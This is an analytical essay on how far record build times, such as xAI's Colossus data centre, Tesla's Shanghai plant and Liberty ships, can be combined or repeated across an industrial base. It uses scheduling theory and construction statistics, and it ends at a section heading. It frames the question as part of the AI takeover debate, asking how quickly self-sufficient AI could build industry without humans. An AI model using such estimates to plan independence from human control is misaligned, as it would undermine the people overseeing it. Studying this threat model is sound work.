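# Whether record construction speeds can be combined or repeated across an industrial base

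## Record builds and the question they raise

Large factories, power stations and data centres usually take a year or more to build, and many take several years, but a few go up much faster. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a new data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which it named Colossus. Musk said the job took 122 days "from start to finish" (Hetzner 2024, *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*). According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect it to take 24 months. Colossus is a *record build*, a facility finished far faster than most of its kind and cited for that reason.

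People often cite a data centre built in four months, or a car factory built in less than a year, to suggest that a whole *industrial base* could perhaps be built at a similar pace. The industrial base is the mines, power plants, factories, tools and transport that together make a society's physical goods, including more of themselves. Musk has drawn a general lesson, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that "any given thing can be sped up." The investment firm BOND compared the 122 days it took to build Colossus with the 234 days that builders need for an average American house. The count for the house starts with the first work on the plot, whereas Colossus, as BOND notes, went into an existing factory building.

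The question matters in the debate about AI takeover, the scenario in which AI systems take control from humans. To outlast humans, AI systems would need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips from an industry that runs without people. *Self-sufficient AI* means AI systems with enough machines and industry to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. How soon such systems could exist depends partly on how fast that industry could be built. The usual measure of its growth is the *doubling time*, the time a stock such as robots or industrial capital takes to double. A *buildout optimist* thinks an AI-run industrial base could double in about a year or two, whether or not they welcome the prospect. A *takeover sceptic* thinks physical constraints would greatly slow or prevent an AI takeover. An optimist can see a data centre built in four months as an example of what becomes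 normal once the usual delays are gone, while a sceptic can see it as a one-off feat that relied on a long supply chain.

### From one site to an industrial base

Getting from one fast site to a fast industrial base takes three further claims, which people often run together.

Combining record speeds across an industrial base assumes that builders can reach them at every step of a chain. An industrial base is full of *serial dependencies*, cases in which one facility must be working before anyone can build or run the next. For example, a smelter needs ore, a machine works needs metal, and a data centre needs chips and power. The longest chain of dependent tasks in a project is its *critical path*, which sets the project's shortest possible duration, however fast the other work goes. Record builds tend to come near the end of such chains. Hetzner reports that xAI got a head start on Colossus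 by taking AI chips that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had already received. The 122-day figure for Colossus doesn't include the years that went into the factories that made those chips.

Whether many sites can build at record speed at once is a separate question, because they compete for the same chips, crews and equipment. Tesla then lacked the chips that sped up xAI. An experienced crew or a rented generator can work at only one site at a time. When many builders order the same transformer in the same year, its makers accumulate a backlog of orders that they have accepted but not yet started or delivered. A backlog lengthens the wait without changing the time the work itself takes, so a builder at the front of the queue can set a record that equally skilled builders further back cannot match.

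Another claim is that the same builders can repeat their record many times. Experience helps them, because the time or cost per unit falls as builders make more units of the same design, an effect called the *learning curve*. But a builder may have used up something on the first record that is hard to find again, such as a large empty building in the right city.

The records are hard to use as evidence for any of these claims because of *selection bias*, the error that arises when people know of cases, or choose them, because of their outcome. Factories that took the usual two years don't get the publicity that record builds do, such as time-lapse videos.

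### What the clocks measured

*Build time* runs from the start of work on site to first useful operation. *Lead time* runs from the decision or order to first useful operation, so it also includes design, permits and waiting for equipment. The headline figures for record builds often don't match either definition.

The construction record for Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the most badly misreported. Caixin Global (2021) said in a photo caption that the factory took 168 work days to finish, and Manufacturing Magazine (2021) counted 168 working days from the permits to the end of construction. The figure originally covered only the plant's power-supply project. *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Powers Up* (Zhang, 2019), drawing on a report by the state news agency Xinhua, counts the 168 working days from the project's formal application to the first transmission of electricity on 17 October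 2019. *Tesla's Gigafactory 3 in Shanghai enters construction spurt* (Monika, 2019) gives the same start and finish, also from Xinhua. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) contains both versions. Its main text counts 168 working days from permits to connecting the electricity, but the line under its headline has the same days ending in "a finished plant".

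The 168 days are working days, which at five a week make almost eight calendar months, although Bloomberg Businessweek called them about six. Caixin Global's *Tesla’s China Plant Is Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019) reports that the utility, State Grid, also gave six months for the connection, but it may have been counting from a later start than the application.

The dates for the factory itself are fairly clear. Tesla signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, got approval to use the land in October, and broke ground on 7 January 2019, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). In its *Q3 2019 Update* (2019), Tesla claimed that the plant went from ground-breaking to "production ready" in ten months. The plant was then making trial cars, and Tesla was still working towards its manufacturing licence. By 30 December output had passed 1,000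 cars a week, Fortune (2019) reported, a rate Tesla had spent months trying to reach at its first factory, in California. The build therefore took between nine and a half and twelve months, depending on whether trial cars count as useful operation, and the lead time from the agreement with the city was fifteen to eighteen months.

That is still quick, but it is only a first phase. A thousand cars a week is about 50,000 a year, and the plan Zhang describes was for 500,000 a year after two to three years of construction. The power line that set the record initially supplied 40,000 kilovolt-amperes, an eighth of the 320,000 in the design.

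It is unclear when the Colossus build started and finished. Counting back 122 days from Musk's announcement of 2 September 2024 gives a start in early May, but according to Hetzner, xAI selected the Memphis site only in June. If the 122 days ended at the first activation, which BigDATAwire (2025) dates to July, the build would have begun in March. Musk did not name the event he was counting from in his post. Tom's Hardware reports that the site had 8 megawatts of power available when it opened in July, and that the local utility raised this to 50 over the summer. Experts estimated that all 100,000 chips would need 155 megawatts, and xAI brought in large portable generators to make up the difference. In December, when an xAI executive announced a huge expansion, the utility was still working to meet the company's initial power requests, according to Fortune (2025). BigDATAwire reported in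 May 2025 that a 150-megawatt substation on the site had joined the grid and that the first phase was complete, roughly eleven months after xAI chose the site.

xAI also started with an existing building, a shuttered Electrolux factory that it repurposed, according to Bisnow. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as "erected from scratch", but that is true of the computers at most.

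Estimates of the usual time to build such a data centre vary. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, put it at "many months to years". The head of Supermicro, which built the servers, told Fortune (2025) that a year or longer was normal, and xAI's figure is the 24 months already mentioned. All three firms have an interest in the record. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who sell data on the industry, give 15 months for a comparable build by xAI's rivals. On these numbers, Colossus went up three to six times faster than usual. Tom's Hardware repeats a far larger ratio from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who compared 19 days for xAI with four years for anyone else, a factor of more than seventy. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the 19 days ran from the arrival of the first rack of servers to the start of training. Four years can hardly be the usual time for that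 stage, so Huang seems to have compared the last stage of one project with the whole of another.

The oldest well-known record is for building the *Robert E. Peary*, a Liberty ship. American yards built 2,751 of these simple cargo vessels between 1941 and 1945, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship*. Workers at Henry Kaiser's yard in Richmond, California, laid the keel at one minute past midnight on 8 November 1942 and launched the hull four days and fifteen and a half hours later, though sources disagree about the minutes. They assembled 250,000 parts weighing 14 million pounds, according to USMM's *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours*. The ship was not yet ready for service at launch. Rickard (2025), in *Liberty Ship Robert E Peary being launched*, gives seven days and fourteen hours from keel to delivery, and the ship sailed on 22 November.

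It is unclear how much of the *Peary* existed before that midnight. Rickard credits much of the speed to large prefabricated parts but does not quantify their share. Grey River Argus' *War Items* (1942), a wire report of the time, describes the ship as 70 per cent complete 48 hours after the keel-laying, which is hard to imagine unless big sections were ready beside the slipway. Maritime Reporter (2014) calls the build a publicity stunt.

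In 2015 Broad Group, a Chinese air-conditioner maker that had turned to modular building, put up a 57-storey tower in Changsha. BD+C reported that Broad assembled the tower in 19 working days and that more than 90 per cent of its components came from the company's own factory. The factory covers 230,000 square metres, more than the tower's total floor area.

| Record | Headline time | Where that timing starts and stops | Usual time for the type | In place beforehand |
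|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis, 2024 | 122 days | Start unclear; stops when the cluster came online, long before full grid power | A year or longer (Fortune); 15 months (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues); 24 months (xAI) | A closed factory building; chips that Tesla had received; portable generators |
| Tesla car factory, Shanghai, 2019 | "168 days"; really about ten months | Ground-breaking to trial production (Tesla) | No firm figure; Tesla's Berlin plant, announced in November 2019, was unfinished in April 2021 (Manufacturing Magazine) | Land and an agreement with the city |
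| Power connection for that factory, 2019 | 168 working days | Application to first electricity, at an eighth of the design supply | About twice as long (Zhang) | A working city grid |
| Liberty ship *Robert E. Peary*, 1942 | 4 days 15 hours | Keel-laying to launch; delivery came three days later | 42 days on average by mid-war (Maritime Reporter); 70 over the whole programme (French Ministry of Culture) | Large prefabricated sections; a yard already making the same ship |
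| Broad Group's 57-storey tower, Changsha, 2015 | 19 working days | Assembly on site | Two years, by the builder's estimate (BD+C) | Over 90 per cent of the components |

The record times for the ship and the tower cover little more than the last stage of the work. Broad compares 19 days with two years, but the two years include forming floors, walls and pipework on site, while the 19 days leave out most of that work because workers had already done it elsewhere. The difference hardly matters to someone who just wants a tower, but it matters a great deal when estimating how fast an industrial base can grow, because the factory that makes the components is part of that base. Prefabrication may eliminate some of the work, since a factory is a more efficient place to do it, but the rest still takes machines, workers and months off site. A builder who wants a hundred towers therefore needs enough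 factory capacity to supply all of them.

The Shanghai and Memphis figures can also mislead because they count only the time to first operation. Both facilities did useful work well before they reached their planned size, so first operation is a fair endpoint as long as nobody credits the builder with full capacity by that date. A model that assumed production of half a million cars a year after 168 days would understate the time by a factor of about two and overstate the output by a factor of ten.

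### What the same builders did next

Some records fell quickly. Before the *Peary*, the *Joseph N. Teal* held the Liberty ship record. The Oregon Shipbuilding Corporation built it in ten days in September 1942, and Bowdoin College's *On the Prow of Liberty* (2021) notes that the record lasted two months. xAI says it doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days, and a second Memphis site followed in 2025.

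Tesla's later plants are a more mixed case. Its battery factory in the same district of Shanghai went from ground-breaking to operation in nine months, between May 2024 and February 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) calls this three months faster than the car factory. So the company did repeat its speed, in the same place and on a much smaller job: the battery plant cost 1.45 billion yuan, the first phase of the car factory 16 billion. Outside China the pace did not carry over so well. The Berlin plant was still under construction some seventeen months after its announcement, longer than Shanghai had needed from its city agreement to its first trial cars. (The Texas plant was unfinished at the same date too, but Tesla had begun it only eight months earlier, which is inside the Shanghai time.)

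Broad Group planned the most ambitious follow-up to a record build but did not get to complete it. After putting up a 30-storey hotel in 15 days, according to Mingtiandi, the company proposed Sky City, a prefabricated tower of 220 storeys and 838 metres that would have been the tallest building in the world. At the hotel's rate of two storeys a day, 220 storeys would take 110 days. At the later Changsha tower's rate of three a day, they would take 73. Broad's schedule was in that range, as it broke ground in 2013 and meant to finish in a matter of months, Construction Management reports. Officials in Changsha then decided that the project lacked the necessary approvals, and by March 2015 it had stalled, according to Mingtiandi. In the meantime, Broad built the 57-storey tower, named Mini Sky City, which had been reduced from 97 storeys because of a nearby airport. A later record by the company,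 reported in Dezeen's *Ten-storey stainless-steel apartment block built in 28 hours*, was for a building of ten storeys.

Approvals stopped Sky City, so its failure is not evidence of a physical limit on building speed, though such a limit may have existed. Bart Leclercq, a structural engineer at WSP, pointed out that Broad's published documents did not mention wind, which is a large force at that height. Dezeen's *Broad Group starts work on world's tallest tower* quotes his view that simple units stacked together would not be stiff enough and the tower would sway. His view was never tested, but if he was right, the calculation of 73 days was wrong from the start, because it used a storeys-per-day figure from shorter buildings, and a 220-storey building cannot be treated as four buildings of 55.

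### What a single record proves

A record build proves that its speed is physically possible for that facility under those conditions. One crew installed and connected 100,000 AI chips in less than a year, and the Shanghai car factory went from open ground to trial cars in less than two years. Selection bias does not weaken this kind of conclusion, because one genuine case is enough to prove that something is possible.

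These records are difficult to repeat mostly because of the conditions under which they were set. In Shanghai, the government wanted the plant. Ivan Su, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg Businessweek that the speed of regulatory approval had surprised him, and he took the quick land purchase and the loans from state-owned banks as signs of Beijing's support. In Memphis, if the Southern Environmental Law Center is right, xAI was willing to act before it had the required permission. Bisnow reports that the group photographed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permission for 15. At Richmond, the workers were so absorbed in the *Peary* that managers had to ask them to stay away when off shift.

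Some of these conditions would matter less to an AI-run builder. Permits might not bind it, and enthusiasm would not run out, so in those respects a record could understate what is possible. But the standing factory shell, the delivered chips, the city grid and the yard full of ship sections were parts of an existing industrial base, and none of the five headline figures includes the time it took to build them. The records also don't include a mine, a smelter, a power station or a chip factory, where much of an industrial base would have to begin.

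## What probability and scheduling theory say about combining records

Colossus and the *Robert E. Peary* became famous because they were built quickly. So did the projects on the best-known list of fast projects, a web page called "Fast" by Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. It gives about two dozen "examples of people quickly accomplishing ambitious things together", from computer code to public works. They include the Empire State Building, built in 410 days, the Pentagon, built in 491 days, and 1,700 miles of the Alaska Highway, built in 234 days in 1942.

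### A list without a denominator

Collison asks readers to send him more entries, but they are unlikely to submit an office block that took the usual time. The list can therefore keep growing without showing how common the listed speeds are. Estimating that requires the number of comparable projects attempted, including slow and abandoned ones. Without that number, a time of 410 days could be a one-in-ten event or a one-in-ten-thousand event. The page does mention a few slow projects, such as a San Francisco bus lane that took about 7,600 days, but Collison picked those because they were slow, so projects that took an ordinary amount of time are still missing.

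Collison also observes that a disproportionate share of his physical infrastructure cases date from before 1970, and asks why. In Nintil's *Building skyscrapers, and spending on major projects* (2018), José Luis Ricón looked beyond individual records by plotting construction speeds for buildings taller than 200 metres. His data were rough and gave times only in whole years. The early towers went up quickly, and the average then settled at a slower rate. Leaving out Broad Group's prefabricated towers and a doubtful case in Pyongyang, he found that the speed of each year's fastest tower had hardly improved in almost a century, and that speeds peaked in the Great Depression. The Empire State Building was therefore remarkable, but it is poor evidence that builders in general used to be faster.

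Collison's list also includes the P-80, the first jet fighter the US Air Force used, which a team designed and delivered in 143 days. Nintil compares it with two other early jets. Germany's Messerschmitt 262 went from design in 1939 to a test flight in 1941, and Britain's Gloster Meteor took from mid-1939 to 1943. Anyone who knew only about the P-80 would badly underestimate how long it took to develop a jet fighter in those years.

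### Why the next build is usually slower

A hypothetical example, not based on measured builds, shows how far a record can be from a typical build. Suppose the build times of some type of facility are *lognormal*, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution suits durations because they cannot fall below zero but can overrun by a lot. If the median is 24 months and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.4, about two builds in three take between 16 and 36 months. The mean is about 26 months because slow builds pull it above the median.

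Suppose builders complete 100 of these facilities independently. Each build has about a 0.7 per cent chance of finishing within 9 months, so the chance that at least one does is about a half. The typical record is therefore about 9 months. With 1,000 builds, it would be less than 7 months, even though no builder had improved.

If only luck separates the builders, the record holder's next build will have a median time of 24 months, the same as any other build. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes this as the simplest case of *regression to the mean*, in which the expected value of a second independent draw is the average, however extreme the first was. Real builders also differ in skill, so part of a good result should carry over. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* explains this partial regression with Francis Galton's example of parents' and children's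 heights, where the correlation between the two determines how much of an extreme value persists.

The same method works for build times when applied to their logarithms. If the correlation between a builder's successive projects is 0.5, a builder who has just taken 9 months would typically take about 15 the next time. With a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 11 months. Forecasting 9 months again assumes a perfect correlation, with no luck involved in the record. xAI's doubling of Colossus in 92 days is a reason to think the correlation is well above zero, and learning can make a second build faster still. But the forecast for the next build should normally lie between the record and the usual time.

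The record holder may not be a particularly good builder. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 1991 model by March in which firms compete for the highest performance and differ in both their average performance and how much their results vary. As the number of competitors grows, variability matters more, and the winner is likely to be the firm with the most erratic results, whatever its average. In construction, that could be a firm that gambles on an untried method or starts before it has its permits. It would set some records and finish other projects very late, but a list like Collison's would include only the records.

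### Five stages in a row

Suppose five of these facilities form a chain, and work on each can begin only when the one before it is running. The average time to complete the chain is the sum of the average times for each stage, 5 × 26, or about 130 months (almost eleven years). Using the record time for every stage instead gives 5 × 9 = 45 months, or under four years.

The 45-month figure assumes that each of the five stages finishes within 9 months. A single stage has a 0.7 per cent chance of doing so. If the stages are independent, the chance that all five do is roughly one in 50 billion. Among 100 complete five-stage chains, the fastest would typically take about 80 months, because a chain with one very quick stage usually has ordinary ones too.

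Much of this delay can be avoided if facilities need each other only in order to run. A smelter cannot run without electricity from a power station, but one crew can build the smelter while another builds the power station. If all five facilities depend on each other only in this way, builders can start them together, and the whole set is typically ready after about 38 months instead of 130. An estimate for an industrial base therefore depends heavily on which dependencies delay construction and which delay only operation. Even when no facility has to wait for another to be built, the set takes longer than the 24 months typical of a single facility.

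### Why parallel work waits for the slowest

Ten facilities that are all needed at once are a worse case. By month 24 each has an even chance of being finished, but the chance that all ten are finished is one in 1,024. For the set to have an even chance, each facility needs a chance of about 93 per cent, which builds of this type do not reach until about month 44.

Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains the effect with dice. If a task takes as many days as a die shows, one task takes 3.5 days on average and two in a row take 7. When two tasks run side by side and the next step needs both, the wait is the higher of the two rolls, which averages about 4.5 days. With ten tasks side by side, the chance that at least one takes six days is 84 per cent.

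Project planners ran into this problem with PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which the US Navy and its consultants developed for the Polaris missile and published in 1959. A planner using PERT gives each task an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration (O, L and P) and takes (O + 4L + P)/6 as the mean. The planner then adds up the means along each path through the project and treats the longest total as the expected duration. This ignores every other path, including any that are only a day shorter and could easily turn out to be the longest. Van Slyke (1963) points out in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* that the resulting error always makes the estimate too short, and PERT's inventors briefly admitted this in their original paper.

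One of those inventors worked out how to correct it. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the expected value of the larger of two normally distributed quantities, and a way to approximate the answer for more than two. For two independent paths with the same mean μ and the same standard deviation σ, the later one finishes on average at

μ + σ/√π,

or about 0.56 standard deviations after the mean. In the running example the mean is 26 months and the standard deviation about 11, so two facilities needed together take about 32 months. (The build times in the example are lognormal, so the formula is only approximate here, but an exact calculation also gives about 32.)

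The US Air Force's PERT forecasts kept going wrong, so it commissioned the RAND Corporation to examine PERT's assumptions. Ballesteros-Pérez reports that in the resulting study, *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), MacCrimmon and Ryavec found that the choice of probability curve for each task hardly mattered, and that the serious error came from ignoring parallel paths. This error was small only if one path was clearly longer than all the others. Schedulers now call it *merge bias* because it arises where paths merge.

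The error varies widely in size. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that MacCrimmon and Ryavec put it at up to 33 per cent in extreme cases but below 5 or 10 per cent in realistic ones. They also cite an example from *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* in which the estimate was 172 per cent too low, presumably as a share of the estimate. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, simulated a project that needed three identical chains of tasks. Each chain took 21 days on average, and the project took 24.

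So merge bias may be a modest correction in an ordinary project. It is much larger for the ten equal facilities in the running example, where the last one takes on average about three-quarters longer than a single facility would. This is partly because the assumed spread is wide, and partly because ten similar facilities lack the single dominant path that keeps the error small. An industrial base has far more than ten facilities, though many of them will not be essential.

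Many paths can merge even within one project. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it. The Coast Guard's review had identified a single risk for the programme. If each of 57 independent tasks had a 99 per cent chance of being on time, there would be a 56 per cent chance that all of them were on time.

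Nine of the ten facilities are typically running by month 36, which may be enough at first if they are power stations. A builder who needs ten can start twelve and use the first ten to finish. This shortens the typical wait from 44 months to about 33 but requires a fifth more construction. Such spare capacity helps most where facilities are interchangeable, and does not help with the only supplier of a vital part.

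Chains can also include parallel work. If each of the five stages consists of ten facilities, and the next stage can't begin until all ten are running, the average total is about 230 months, or nineteen years. That is five times the estimate based on the record, even though every facility took a normal time to build.

### When favourable conditions come together

Fast builds usually have several causes acting together, which the calculations so far ignore by treating speed as luck. Suppose that a record needs six conditions: a clear site, a simple design, parts in stock, a full crew, quick approvals and an owner who decides promptly. If each condition holds in half of all projects and they are independent, all six hold in 1.6 per cent of projects (one-half to the sixth power). If the stages of a five-stage chain are also independent of each other, all five would meet all six conditions about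 once in a billion attempts.

Independence is a poor assumption because one good organiser can bring about several of the conditions. For example, *Building Fast and Slow* describes how the Empire State Building's owners, architects, engineers and main contractor worked through the design together, in a group that one of the architects called a "Board of Directors". They chose standard building systems and used only 18 variants for 5,704 aluminium panels. They lobbied the mayor, who changed the building code to allow stronger steel just as workers began to erect it. When a quarry could not supply the chosen marble in time, they switched to another stone and eventually bought a quarry in Germany. They also arranged the work so that, as far as possible, no trade had to wait for another, which reduced merge bias by removing points where paths meet.

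The six conditions can coincide far more often if they have a common cause. Suppose the example is changed so that half of all projects have an excellent organiser, and each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding with one and a 10 per cent chance without. Each condition still holds in half of all projects, as before, but all six now hold together in 27 per cent, about seventeen times as often as under independence. If an excellent organiser always secured all six, they would hold together in half of all projects.

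Governments at war can play the same role. Collison's list includes Marinship, a shipyard near San Francisco that Bechtel built for the US Maritime Commission in 1942. The Commission's telegram arrived on 2 March, Bechtel chose a site the next day, and officials approved the proposal ten minutes into the presentation. The yard finished its first ship 197 days after the telegram. Both stages, building the yard and then the ship, went fast because one customer wanted both and had the power to remove obstacles. Nintil sees a similar pattern in many of Collison's cases, where war, the Cold War or the race to build the tallest tower created urgency.

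Correlation weakens the case against combining records. If one cause made all five stages in the chain fast or slow together, about one chain in 140 would finish within 45 months, instead of practically none. The average chain would still take 130 months, because chains that were slow throughout would offset the fast ones. With ten parallel facilities, correlation also lowers the average time until all of them finish. Clark's method gives the extra wait for two equal paths with correlation ρ as σ√((1 − ρ)/π). This falls to zero at perfect correlation, because all the facilities finish on the same day.

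Something that speeds up one site may be too scarce to supply many sites at once. Paul Starrett, whose firm built the Empire State Building, wrote in his memoirs that the strain gave him "a rather severe nervous breakdown". He could not have run ten such sites at once. A reader commented under the Nintil essay that the Depression also helped, because suppliers had little other work and the plumbers' union had a list of unemployed members eager for jobs. That advantage existed because so few people were building, and it would vanish if everyone built at once. Competition for crews and parts can even make the correlation between sites negative, and the wait for the last site to finish is then longer than if the sites were independent.

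### Moving the whole distribution

A buildout optimist can accept this arithmetic but object that it only gives the odds of repeatedly drawing fast builds from today's distribution of build times. A capable AI builder might shift the whole distribution toward faster builds. It could plan every site as carefully as the Empire State Building's board did and, unlike Starrett, work on a thousand sites at once. If the favourable conditions held on every project, 9 months might become the ordinary build time, and five such builds in a row would not require luck.

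This is the best answer to the argument from selection bias, and it makes the records relevant again, provided that AI could reliably supply the conditions behind them. Of the six conditions listed, AI management might well provide the simple design and the prompt decisions every time. Parts in stock are harder to guarantee, because someone has to make them. If the other five conditions became certain and parts remained available only half the time, all six would hold on half of the projects, up from 1.6 per cent. But all six would hold throughout a chain of five projects only about 3 per cent of the time, and ten sites drawing on the same stock might do worse than that.

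The running example makes it possible to compare what different changes would do. All times are in months, and builds are independent.

| Case | Median build | Log standard deviation | Fastest of 100 | Five stages in a row, average | Last of ten, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 | 0.4 | 9 | 130 | 44 |
| Same median, wider spread | 24 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 144 | 59 |
| Lower median, same relative spread | 9 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 49 | 16 |
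| Lower median, narrow spread | 9 | 0.1 | 7 | 45 | 10.5 |

Chains of builds speed up mainly when the median falls. Parallel facilities also need a narrower spread, because the group is finished only when its slowest build is. The column for the fastest build is a poor guide to either. When the spread widens and the median stays the same, the record falls from 9 months to 5.5, but both the chain and the group of ten become slower. When the median falls to 9 months and the spread narrows, the record falls only from 9 months to 7, although an industrial base could now grow about three times as fast.

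Even a new record every year would not show that record speeds can be repeated across an industrial base. Mathematicians who study record-breaking separate several causes. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) treats both a rising average and a widening spread as sources of new records. *Records in a changing world* adds a growing number of attempts. The chance that this year's attempts include a new record is this year's number divided by the total number so far. If the number of builds doubles every year, about half of all years will bring a new record with no change in how well anyone builds. In sport, the number of competitors grew too slowly to explain how often records fell, so researchers also modeled improving athletes. In a construction boom, the number of builds could grow fast enough to explain frequent records without any improvement.

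To tell whether construction is getting faster in general or a record was just lucky, one therefore has to look at ordinary builds. If AI or anything else is making construction faster in general, the median build time for a given type of facility should fall. For groups of facilities that are needed together, the gap between typical and slow builds should narrow too. The data have to include every project that started. During a boom, the median for finished projects alone is too short, because the slow projects among the recent starts are still under way. A change in the mix of projects can also make construction look faster than it is, for instance if more builders start with an empty factory, as xAI did, and build time is counted only from when they move in.

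The past gives some reason to doubt that the distribution moves easily. Potter (2025), in *Labor Productivity in Construction*, notes that by some estimates American construction productivity rose by a factor of only 1.1 between 1947 and 2010, and the skyscrapers Ricón studied showed no lasting gain in speed over an even longer period. Productivity is output per worker, so a site can build faster by adding workers without becoming more productive. Both findings also come from a time when people managed every site. Decades of better machines and computers did little to change either figure, so an optimist needs a reason to expect more from AI. The obvious one is that AI would replace the managers and, with robots, the workers, whereas earlier tools only assisted them.

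## Statistics on ordinary build times and on many builds at once

Researchers have measured ordinary build times for factories, public works, ships and nuclear reactors. Their studies cover whole groups of projects, including slow ones, so they avoid most of the selection bias that makes record builds hard to use. Fewer studies examine what happens to waiting times, costs and results when many builders work at once.

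### Factories and public works

*The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) used newspaper and trade-journal articles to time new plants for companies in Compustat, a database of listed firms. It measured the time from a company's announcement that it would build to the end of construction, which is close to lead time. The average was around two years in most industries. It did not change between booms and recessions, and larger plants generally took no longer than smaller ones. Only 9 per cent of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects, but the articles may have missed some cases because companies tend to publicise openings more than cancellations.

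*K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2024) uses a much larger sample from India. A data firm there tracks construction projects worth more than 10 million rupees (150,000 to 300,000 dollars), from steel plants and canals to office blocks, and most of its records date from the mid-1990s onwards. The 42,691 completed projects took a median of two and a half years from announcement to completion, and a mean of about three and a half. One project in ten took ten years or longer, and one in twenty took more than fifteen.

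Even these times are probably underestimates, because they leave out unfinished projects. Only 40 per cent of the roughly 107,000 projects in the database were complete. Sponsors had formally abandoned 5 per cent, the data firm had lost track of about 30 per cent, and most of the rest were still under way.

A spread this wide matters when many facilities are needed at once. Ten facilities built in parallel require the 93 per cent level, which completed Indian projects reach only after more than ten years, over four times the median. In the hypothetical example, reaching that level took less than twice the median. The Indian sample mixes railways with warehouses, which widens the spread, but industry accounts for only 30 per cent of the variation, so most of it is between projects in the same industry.

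In India, a project that cost 1 per cent more took 0.18 per cent longer, so one that cost ten times as much took about one and a half times as long. The rise is steeper for American public works. Among state and local projects completed in 2000–01, the US Census Bureau found that highway projects worth less than $250,000 took five months on average from the start of work to completion, and those worth $10 million or more took almost 33. Koeva Brooks found no effect of size on build time, possibly because the factories in her sample were all fairly large. Even in the American figures, cost rises much faster than time, presumably because a larger site has room for more crews. Large facilities therefore need not slow a buildout much, provided the extra crews exist.

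### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors are among the best-documented large industrial facilities, because the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a database of nearly all of them. Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization*, analysed 709 reactors on which construction began between 1951 and 2013, timing each from the start of construction to grid connection. The median was 72 months, and half of the reactors took between 56 and 101 months. The fastest took 22 months, and the longest time recorded was 493 months, or 41 years. Because 55 of the reactors were still unfinished when the data ended, the eventual times will be somewhat longer.

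The fastest reactor took 22 months, less than a third of the median time. Chance alone could produce a gap of this size, so the record doesn't show that builders could generally work three times as fast. The middle half of the reactor times fits a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 0.44 in the natural logarithm, close to the 0.4 in the hypothetical example. In 709 random draws from that curve, the fastest time would typically be about 19 months. Reactor size probably also contributed to the gap, because the sample ranges from small early reactors to units of up to 1,660 megawatts, and larger ones took longer. Either way, 22 months is a poor forecast for a large reactor today.

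Asia had the shortest median build time, 56 months, compared with 84 months in both the Americas and the Eastern bloc. China's repeated use of the same designs may partly explain Asia's shorter time. After allowing for size, type and economic conditions, Csereklyei and colleagues found that construction had become steadily slower over the decades. The seven reactors that started up in 2024 took longer still, averaging 9.6 years from the start of construction to grid connection, according to WISE (2025), a group that campaigns against nuclear power. With only seven reactors, one long delay can add a year or more to the average.

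| Group of projects | What the clock measures | Typical time | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plants of listed companies (Koeva Brooks) | Announcement to end of construction | About 24 months (average) | 9 per cent of firms delayed or abandoned projects |
| Completed Indian projects of all kinds (Fernandes and Rigato) | Announcement to completion | 30 months (median) | One in ten took 120 months or more |
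| US state and local highway projects of $10 million or more (Census Bureau) | Start of work to completion | 33 months (average) | Smallest highway projects averaged 5 months |
| Nuclear reactors worldwide (Csereklyei and colleagues) | Start of construction to grid connection | 72 months (median) | Fastest 22 months; a quarter took more than 101 |

### Delays against the schedule

The best-known statistics on large projects measure whether they met their plans. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, has collected more than 16,000 outcomes in about 24 categories, including dams, highways, IT systems and Olympic Games. His co-author Dan Gardner describes the collection in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5 per cent of the projects in this database went over budget, over schedule or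 both. More recently, Alexander Budzier of Oxford University said in Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) that only about 0.5 per cent of more than 22,000 projects met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits.

The 91.5 per cent includes projects that finished on time but overspent, though people sometimes quote it as the share that finished late. It also counts a delay of a week the same as a delay of ten years. Delays are measured against the owner's plan, so a factory that takes 30 months is late if the plan was 24 months and early if it was 36.

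Figures for delay alone vary widely. *Time and cost performance of design build projects* covers projects in which a single contractor handles both design and construction. More than 75 per cent of them finished on time or early, although more than half went over budget. In India, a World Bank report found that more than half of road projects took at least 50 per cent longer than planned. Koeva Brooks's 9 per cent for private factories is far below both Flyvbjerg's rate and the Indian one. A listed company building another factory of a familiar kind has an easier job than governments, which run many of the world's largest and most unusual projects.

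Flyvbjerg's data therefore say little about how fast an industrial base could grow, but they are a strong reason to distrust planned dates.

### How extra orders lengthen the wait

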